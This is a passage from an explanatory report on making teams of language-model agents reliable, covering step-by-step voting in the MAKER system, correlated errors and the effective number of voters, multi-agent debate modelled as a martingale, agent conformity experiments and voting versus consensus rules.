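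2. It counts each remaining answer as one vote for that exact move and position.
3. It stops when one answer has k more votes than any other, and passes the new position to the next agent.

Meyerson and colleagues call the stopping rule **first-to-ahead-by-k**. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and set k to 3. In one full run, the system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

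The number of votes it needs grows surprisingly slowly. Suppose that on each step an agent gives the right answer with probability p, above one half, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. The lead of the right answer goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. For every sequence of votes that ends in a win, there is a mirror-image sequence, with right and wrong votes exchanged, that ends in a loss. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins the step with probability

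p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + r^k), where r = (1 − p)/p.

All s steps are right with probability (1 + r^k)^(−s). For this to be at least some target t, r^k can't exceed t^(−1/s) − 1, which is very close to ln(1/t)/s when s is large. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ [ln s + ln(1/ln(1/t))] / ln(p/(1 − p)), approximately.

So k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of finishing without any error, the required lead is:

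| Error rate per step | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s. The rule is more efficient than a fixed panel because it takes extra votes only on steps where the answers disagree. At a 1% error rate per vote, a majority of five would get about 10 of a million steps wrong. Waiting for a lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per step and leaves a 1% chance of any error across the million steps.

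The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, but in the experiment some steps were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong or badly formatted responses helped. Most responses had an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, but those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. When Meyerson and colleagues instead allowed long responses and repaired faulty formats, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. When each answer is a single move, discarding a malformed one and asking again takes little extra computation, although developers are usually inclined to repair it.

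### Tasks that can be divided into steps

MAKER needs steps small enough that agents give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The steps must also have answers that a program can compare exactly, and each agent must be able to work from a short description of the current state. Tasks that may meet these conditions include doing long calculations, applying fixed rules to a large set of records, and following a detailed procedure.

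Larger steps make voting much more expensive. If an agent makes 1,000 moves per call with a 1% error rate per move, two correct votes have to match on all 1,000 moves, and an agent gets them all right only about once in 23,000 attempts. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a million-move task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as it would with one move per call.

The puzzle is an unusually favourable case because the prompt included a correct strategy and the agents only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve it without any language model. If the strategy had been wrong, the agents could have voted almost unanimously for a million bad moves. A market analysis has no such procedure to follow. Deciding which question to research next has no single right answer, and a bad choice can waste all the work that follows.

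Voting on each step does address one weakness of voting on finished work. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a vote at the end came too late to fix an early wrong action, whereas MAKER votes on each step before another agent builds on it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses how errors spread and die out in networks of agents, also attributes MAKER's result to combining small steps with repeated votes on each one.

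Meyerson and colleagues have also begun testing a version in which the agents find the steps themselves. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, a task whose pieces still have exact answers.

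## Correlated errors: when many agents count as few

When four of five agents wrongly list 91 as a prime, their agreement makes the answer look more reliable than it is. Agents' errors are **correlated** when they fail on the same questions more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. Voting among separately written programs works best if the programs fail independently, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.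 The students had worked separately, so copying can't explain the overlap. Several had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that votes are independent. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still be more reliable than its average member when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough.

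### Sources of shared errors

Some questions are hard for everyone. The number 91 looks prime because it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so agents with nothing else in common may all get it wrong. Suppose agents err 10% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, and their mistakes on any given question are independent. Each agent has an overall error rate of 30%, so two unrelated agents would both be wrong 9% of the time. In fact both are wrong on (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 13% of questions. If e is the error rate and b the probability that both agents err, the correlation between their errors is

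r = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)),

which here is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. Difficulty alone has produced it.

Agents may also share training data or a base model. If many web pages wrongly list 91 as a prime, models from different companies may all have learned the mistake. Outsiders can't always see the link. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer. The two models chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related.

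The last source is a shared input, such as a faulty document or a misleading prompt. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, gave corrupted items to eight model services and asked for exact repairs. The average failure rate was about the same whether each service received its own randomly drawn corruption of an item (59.2%) or all eight received the same one (59.9%). But the share of items on which all eight failed rose from 4.6% to 7.0% when the corruption was shared. A developer who tested each service separately would have missed this change. The experiment didn't meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

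Even with separate corruptions, all eight services failed together about three times as often as the 1.5% expected if their failures were independent (0.592⁸). Removing a shared input therefore leaves other sources of correlation in place.

### The effective number of voters

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlation into a number of voters. If n voters have an average pairwise correlation of r, they count as

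n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.3 count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6.

The formula comes from the variance of the vote share. If n independent voters are each right with probability p, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. The effective number is the number of independent voters whose vote share would have the same variance.

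| Correlation | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If voters' errors have correlation r, the effective number of voters can't exceed 1/r, however many vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case in trading signals from language models. The correlation was 0.96, so three votes counted as 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

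Accuracy has a ceiling too. Turkmen and colleagues work it out in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) by giving each model a hidden score on every question, made up of one part common to all models and one part of its own. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If each model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of models errs with probability

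Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that each err 20% of the time, this floor is 0.4% at ρ = 0.1, 6.2% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.5. The correlation between the errors themselves is lower than ρ. At ρ = 0.3 it is only about 0.16, so a fairly modest correlation is enough to stop a vote from ever getting below a 6% error rate.

The effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how good a panel is. Adding agents that answer at random raises it, because their errors are uncorrelated with anyone else's, even though those agents contribute nothing. The formula also counts two agents as failing together when they give different wrong answers, which does much less harm than giving the same wrong answer in a vote with many possible answers.

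An estimate of how many independent agents a group is worth should use the correlation between the agents' errors, not their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth only 1.6 independent evaluations, using a correlation of about 0.52 between their answers. But good models agree partly because they are right. This method would count five perfect models as one, because they would always give the same answers.

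### Nine votes with an occasional shared failure

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, work through an exact model of nine agents that answer yes-or-no questions. In ordinary cases each agent errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the majority errs 1.96% of the time. In one case out of ten, a shared failure such as a bad document raises every agent's error rate to 80%. The majority is then wrong 98.04% of the time, so its overall error rate is

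0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 98.04% = 11.57%.

Correlation explains only part of the increase from 1.96% to 11.57%, because the shared failure also raises each agent's error rate from 20% to 26%. Nine independent agents with a 26% error rate would produce a wrong majority 5.7% of the time. The higher error rate therefore accounts for a little under 4 points of the increase, and correlation accounts for about 6.

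In this model the correlation is 0.17, and the formula gives 3.8 effective voters. The majority's actual error rate is close to the 11.4% rate of five independent voters. The effective number is therefore only a rough guide to how often the majority is wrong, even when the correlation is known exactly.

The model also covers teams in which three group leaders each collect three votes. If each leader passes on only the winning answer, the overall error rate rises from 11.57% to 12.42%. This is because an answer can win with only four of the nine votes, if it gets two in each of two groups and none in the third. Leaders can avoid this by passing on the vote counts.

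### Which votes to check

Suppose a verifier can check only about a quarter of the answers. Most people would start with the close votes, which is correct in the model above. Krishnamaneni and Kurni assume a verifier that errs 2% of the time and whose answer replaces the majority's. Checking the 5–4 and 6–3 votes, which are 26% of all cases, lowers the error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06%.

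If the shared failure raises each agent's error rate to 90% instead of 80%, checking the close votes becomes worse than checking at random, with an error rate of 9.98% compared with 9.41%. This reversal is explained by how often the majority is wrong at each margin, which follows from the model's assumptions.

| Vote | Majority wrong, 80% error in a shared failure | Majority wrong, 90% error in a shared failure |
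|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

If each agent errs 80% of the time in a shared failure and is right 80% of the time in an ordinary case, nine agents are all wrong in 13% of shared failures (0.8⁹) and all right in 13% of ordinary cases. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of case, and it is wrong 10% of the time, which is how often shared failures occur. If agents instead err 90% of the time in shared failures, all nine are wrong in 39% of them (0.9⁹), so a unanimous vote raises the probability that the case is a shared failure.

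In the second regime, checking close votes wastes most of the checks on 6–3 votes, where only 4% of majorities are wrong. The best policy checks unanimous votes first and then 5–4 votes, which lowers the error rate to 6.73%. These results depend on the verifier staying reliable during a shared failure. If it always fails along with the agents, checking every vote is slightly worse than checking none.

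A developer can't tell from the votes alone which regime applies. To find out where the majority goes wrong, the developer needs a sample of cases with known answers, drawn from every vote margin.

In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They were wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed, and the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time when at least one dissented. Split votes were therefore the better ones to check for this panel, but the error rate among unanimous votes was still far above the roughly 0.02% expected if the models erred independently.

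### How correlated language models are

The judges' errors in Kohli's panel had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2 independent ones. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

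Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. When all nine models differed from the annotators, about half of the disagreements came from the models answering "contradiction" too readily. This looks more like a shared convention than nine failures of reasoning, but a vote can't correct it in either case.

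Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers adjusted for who developed them.

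Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each picks according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65%. If they actually agree 79% of the time, CAPA is about 0.4. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. This resembles Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

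*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between pairs of models was 0.498, which is high. Zinner then fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, practically zero. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs had enough questions in common to include. In a second test, ten model services answered the same 1,500 new questions, and a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

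These results are compatible because they measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% and 42%, against 33% and 13% by chance |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond what average accuracy predicts | Rises with accuracy |
| Zinner | Joint failure beyond what question difficulty predicts | −0.018 |

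CAPA adjusts for each model's average accuracy, but not for differences in question difficulty. In the earlier example, where agents err on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, two otherwise unrelated models have a CAPA of 0.19 on two-option questions. Zinner's adjustment removes this overlap, but it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it can't remove the tendency to choose the same wrong option. Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder, but they were explaining why similarity rises with accuracy, not why models overlap at all.

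Zinner's method estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so a question would count as difficult if every model had learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. The near-zero figure therefore doesn't rule out shared training as a cause. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but the contrast suggests that many questions are hard for models in particular.

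A majority vote fails when most agents get the question wrong, whether they share a defect or the question is hard. But the cause affects which remedy will work. A new document may fix an error that came from a bad source, while an equally capable model from another company will probably fail on the same hard question.

### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice tests. Wei, Mueller and colleagues studied a task closer to professional judgement in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026). They had up to eight models from different developers review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the original human reviews.

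Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as the humans' scores agreed with each other. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors. The eight reviews combined also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. That measure doesn't count valid problems that only the models noticed, so it doesn't show that the AI reviews were worse overall.

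In another part of the study, nine models each read a paper's reviews and decided whether to accept the paper. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. A system that trusts unanimous decisions would have let all of these through.

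The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the conference read those same reviews before making its decision. Models that read them should therefore agree with the decision more often. The decision also isn't an objective measure of a paper's quality. The 11.2% is good evidence that nine agreeing models can all depart from a human committee's judgement, but the study doesn't show that AI reviews double the number of real mistakes.

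A single AI review may still be excellent. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This fits with Wei and colleagues' results, since a very good reviewer can add little to seven others like it. An editor who already has one AI review would probably gain more from a human review than from another model's.

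### Kinds of diversity that reduce correlation

Simple changes do very little to reduce correlated errors. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options and added randomness to the models' answers, and the average correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Using models from different companies helps a little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In the larger of Kim, Garg and colleagues' two leaderboards, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Zinner grouped models by the questions they failed, and the groups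 hardly matched the developers. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that a different internal design, such as Mamba in place of the usual transformer, may not be enough to avoid correlated errors either.

Choosing the best model from each company can make the judges' errors more correlated. When Kohli did this, the seven remaining judges counted as only 1.9 independent voters, because the strongest models tended to fail on the same hard items. Stronger models can still be the better choice. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank applicants, and the firms hired the best-qualified people when they used each company's latest model. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the correlation.

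Giving agents separate evidence should help when their shared errors come from the evidence. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that two human reviewers who see the same AI report may repeat its mistakes and examine the same parts of a paper, so an editor might do better to give the report to only one of them. Zinner's repair experiment also supports separating evidence, since eight services failed together less often when each had its own corrupted input. But separate evidence isn't always the most effective change. In an earlier study, Zinner predicted that varying the source of evidence would reduce joint failure more than replacing one model service with another, and the prediction failed in both tests.

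Adding a person seems to bring more independence than adding another model. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This comparison is biased towards the humans, because the annotators' own majority defined the right answers. Wei and colleagues' finding about human reviewers also supports the idea that people are more independent, though they too used human judgements as the standard. They also tested six ways of making AI panels more independent, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

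A developer who has to rely on models can measure which ones fail together instead of guessing from their brand names. In Kohli's data, about 200 items with known answers were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the choice of models matters. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and saved the cost of a ninth vote.

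## Debate: agents that read each other before the vote

A vote works best when agents make different mistakes. If four of five agents, working separately, list 91 as a prime, the vote returns the wrong count, 26. In a **debate**, agents read each other's answers and revise their own before the system takes a final answer. The four would read the fifth agent's note that 91 is 7 × 13, and they could check the multiplication and correct their lists. But the fifth agent would also read four lists that include 91, and might add 91 to its own.

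### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that most later studies follow:

1. Each agent answers the question by itself and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' responses, with an instruction to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
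3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds, usually between two and five.
4. The system takes a majority vote among the latest answers.

In their main tests, Du and colleagues had three agents debate for two rounds, which worked better than a vote among separate answers. In some debates, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote among the starting answers could not have done. They also noticed that the models agreed with each other rather readily.

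A debate still ends in a vote, so the fairest comparison is with a vote among the same agents' first answers. Comparing a debate with a single agent mixes any gain from the discussion with gains from voting on several answers.

"Debate" has a second meaning in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may know less than either of them. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) treats this kind of debate as separate because its purpose is to help someone supervise the models, not to improve a joint answer. Results for one kind don't carry over to the other. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that hearing a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but this isn't evidence that agents vote better after reading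 each other's answers.

### Debate against a vote on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. They also tested a centralized version, in which one agent combines its peers' responses into an updated answer each round. The table gives average accuracy with and without the arithmetic test.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | Llama 3.1 8B, without arithmetic |
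|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 71.1% | 67.6% | 64.7% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 69.3% | 60.9% | 58.9% |

The vote had the best average for both models, although a two-round debate uses three times as many responses. With Qwen, the vote's lead over a two-round debate came entirely from the arithmetic test, and the two methods tied on the other six tests. With Llama, the vote led by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic. Five rounds of debate did worse than two for both models, and with Qwen they did worse on average than a single agent.

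With Qwen, voting raised accuracy on arithmetic from 81% to 99%, but accuracy with debate was only 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. When the debate used a central agent, accuracy was 43% after two rounds. The central agent also did badly on school mathematics (73%, compared with 94% for voting), but it slightly beat voting on medical and common-sense questions. Debate seems to have done the most harm where a majority vote on the separate answers was already almost always right.

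### Why debate may leave the average agent no better off

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of debate, which rests on four premises:

- An agent's belief consists of a weight for each possible answer.
- The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight.
- After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.
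- On average, the agents it reads believe in the right answer as strongly as it does.

Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five give the right answer, so the expected weights after one round are 6 and 4, and the belief stays at 0.6. In a particular debate, the belief may rise to 0.7 because four agents happen to be right, or fall to 0.5 because only two are, but these changes cancel out on average.

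In general, if an agent's weights add up to A, its belief in the right answer is p, and the n agents it reads have an average belief of q, its expected belief after the round is

(Ap + nq) / (A + n).

This equals p whenever q equals p. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a **martingale**. If the agents differ in ability, q is above p for a weak agent and below p for a strong one, so the weak agent tends to improve and the strong one tends to get worse. Choi and colleagues extend the result to such teams by showing that a measure of the whole group's belief is still a martingale.

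The theorem is about the average agent, so it doesn't rule out the vote getting worse. In the example, a vote among the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. All five agents have updated on the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together. That would explain why a vote after the debate did no better than a single agent in the arithmetic results.

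*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured this loss of independence. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. When the agents spent twelve rounds reconsidering their own answers without reading anyone else's, they counted as 1.70 to 2.10. So when a system reports "all three agents agree" after a long debate, that agreement represents little more than one opinion. Saving the first answers and reporting how many of those agreed would be more informative.

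### Rules that favour correct answers

If an ordinary debate is neutral on average, a rule that protects correct answers should improve it. Choi and colleagues tested three such rules with Qwen2.5-7B:

- **Oracle:** once an agent gives the right answer, it keeps it. This requires the answer key, so it only shows how much a perfect rule could gain.
- **Conformist:** an agent keeps its answer if that answer matched the majority in the previous round.
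- **Follower:** an agent adopts the previous majority's answer with a probability of 30%, and otherwise writes a new one.

After five rounds, the oracle rule reached an average accuracy of 82.9%, the follower rule 75.8% and the conformist rule 75.2%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate. The two practical rules beat ordinary debate at every debate length tested, but neither ever reached the 76.9% accuracy of a vote without debate. Both rules pull agents back towards an earlier majority, so they mainly recover accuracy that the debate had lost.

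### Whether agents only count answers

The third premise is the most doubtful. In the model, an agent that reads "91 = 7 × 13" counts it as one vote for 25, the same as an answer with no explanation, whereas debate is meant to give good reasons more weight.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models reasons as extra weight on the answers they support. Reading them raises an agent's belief in the right answer only if that answer's share of the extra weight exceeds the agent's current belief in it. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one. If the reasons add 4 to the right answer and 1 to the wrong one, its belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.67. If they add 2 and 3, it falls to 0.53. Persuasive reasons for a wrong answer therefore make debate worse than counting votes without it.

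Two other papers reach similar results from different starting points. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs drift towards the truth if agents state their confidence and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same drift from each agent's private critique of the discussion, and trains models to make those critiques more accurate. All three results assume that agents have a signal that favours the truth, so only experiments can show whether real agents have one.

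Zhao, Zhang and colleagues held the proposed answers fixed and changed only the evidence that came with them. Correct evidence changed the models' decisions, which contradicts the idea that agents merely count. They also split the difference between debate and a vote into three parts:

gain = correct minority answers recovered + new correct answers − correct majorities lost.

Suppose that on 100 questions the first vote is right on 70, a minority of agents has the right answer on 15, and no agent has it on the other 15. A debate that recovers 6 of the minority answers, finds 1 new answer and overturns 4 correct majorities gains 3 questions. If it overturns 9, it loses 2. Correct majorities are common, so overturning a small share of them can cancel the gain from recovering a large share of the minority answers. This would explain why *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful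 Cases* (2026) found only a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses that offset each other.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that a small older model, Qwen2.5-3B, did not improve from one debate round to the next, as the martingale model predicts. The newer Qwen3-4B did improve, and its debates averaged 74.8% on eight tests, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate samples at the same budget. But most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions about moral scenarios, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven tests, debate averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%. In the study by Choi and colleagues, a single test likewise accounts for all of voting's advantage with Qwen.

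### Agents that give up correct answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the votes of ten three-agent teams before and after two rounds of debate. The teams were built from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest loss was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the accuracy of a team with one Llama and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On the same test, the accuracy of a team with one agent of each kind rose from 58% to 63%. Each test had only 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

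The agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, which is when the team most needs the agent to keep it. When Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, the harmful changes didn't decrease, and in many cases they increased.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found the opposite pattern among 23 small models: helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. The difference between the two counts is the change in the average agent's accuracy, so the studies do disagree, perhaps because they used different models. Debate among three agents over three rounds beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of the four tasks. But a vote among nine separate samples, which costs about the same, matched debate on three tasks and beat it by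 2.3 points on common-sense questions. Most of the helpful changes happened in the first exchange, so a developer who wants a debate has little reason to run more than one or two rounds.

### Conformity without a right answer

Several reports in August 2026 described AI agents that fall in line with a majority. They concern an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published that month. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then repeatedly pick an agent at random, show it everyone else's current choice, and ask it to choose again. If N agents are split so that the first option leads by a share m (from −1 to 1), the probability that an agent chooses it is approximately

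½[1 + tanh(βm)].

De Marzo and colleagues call β the **majority force**. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others, and at high values it almost always chooses the majority's option. A value of 3.75 matched how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents reached agreement. If 60% of a group favours one option, m is 0.2, and an agent with that majority force chooses that option 82% of the time. An agent that copied a randomly chosen peer would choose it 60% of the time.

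This departs from the martingale model in a different way. If agents follow majorities this strongly, debate pushes the group towards whichever answer was ahead, right or wrong. The average agent then becomes about as accurate as the first vote, but the group's final answer is the same as a vote without the debate would have given.

The experiment can't show that conformity causes mistakes, because neither option was correct. The agents also gave no reasons and had no memory of earlier rounds. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment didn't test whether agents can resist a wrong majority.

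*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) tested whether models conform to other participants' answers, using simple visual questions such as which of two colours matches a third. Models that answered almost perfectly alone often gave the wrong answer after reading that all the other participants had chosen it. The effect was stronger on harder images. It fell sharply when just 20% of the other participants gave the right answer, and nearly disappeared when half did.

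This suggests that one correct agent in a debate helps the other agents more than itself. In the primes example, each of the four mistaken agents sees one correct list and three wrong ones, while the correct agent sees four lists that all include 91.

### Conformity in current models

Most of these experiments used small or old models, but conformity hasn't disappeared in newer ones. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it preferred and how often it used them. It then chose between two of these words, or between one of them and a word it had never used, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked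 the one it favoured less.

| Word that the ten others chose | Average increase in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model had often used itself | 49 percentage points |
| An unused word close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| An unused word with some of the same meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For words the models already used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five participants had nearly the same effect as ten.

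Several words can fit a blank, so switching from one good word to another isn't a mistake, and deferring to ten people on a matter of taste may be sensible. The pattern still matters for debate, because agents built on similar models often find the same mistakes plausible. Debate should therefore remove one agent's bizarre mistake more reliably than a mistake the whole team is inclined to make.

### Voting or consensus after a discussion

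Some systems end a discussion when enough agents agree, instead of holding a vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents. Three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert roles discussed each question. The agents held a discussion under every rule, so the study doesn't show whether discussing was better than voting straight away.

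| Test | One agent, step-by-step reasoning | Voting rules, average | Consensus rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (several-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

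Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning tasks, where they report that voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher on average. Almost all of that advantage comes from the reading test and the murder mysteries, since the two kinds of rule tied on StrategyQA. On knowledge questions, consensus led by a smaller 2.8 points, and on two of the three tests its lead was within the spread between repeated runs. The recommendation is therefore weak evidence about which rule will work better on a new task.

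Agreeableness also caused problems under approval voting, where an agent may support as many answers as it likes. Agents often approved all of them, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision, so a voting rule for agents should force them to choose.

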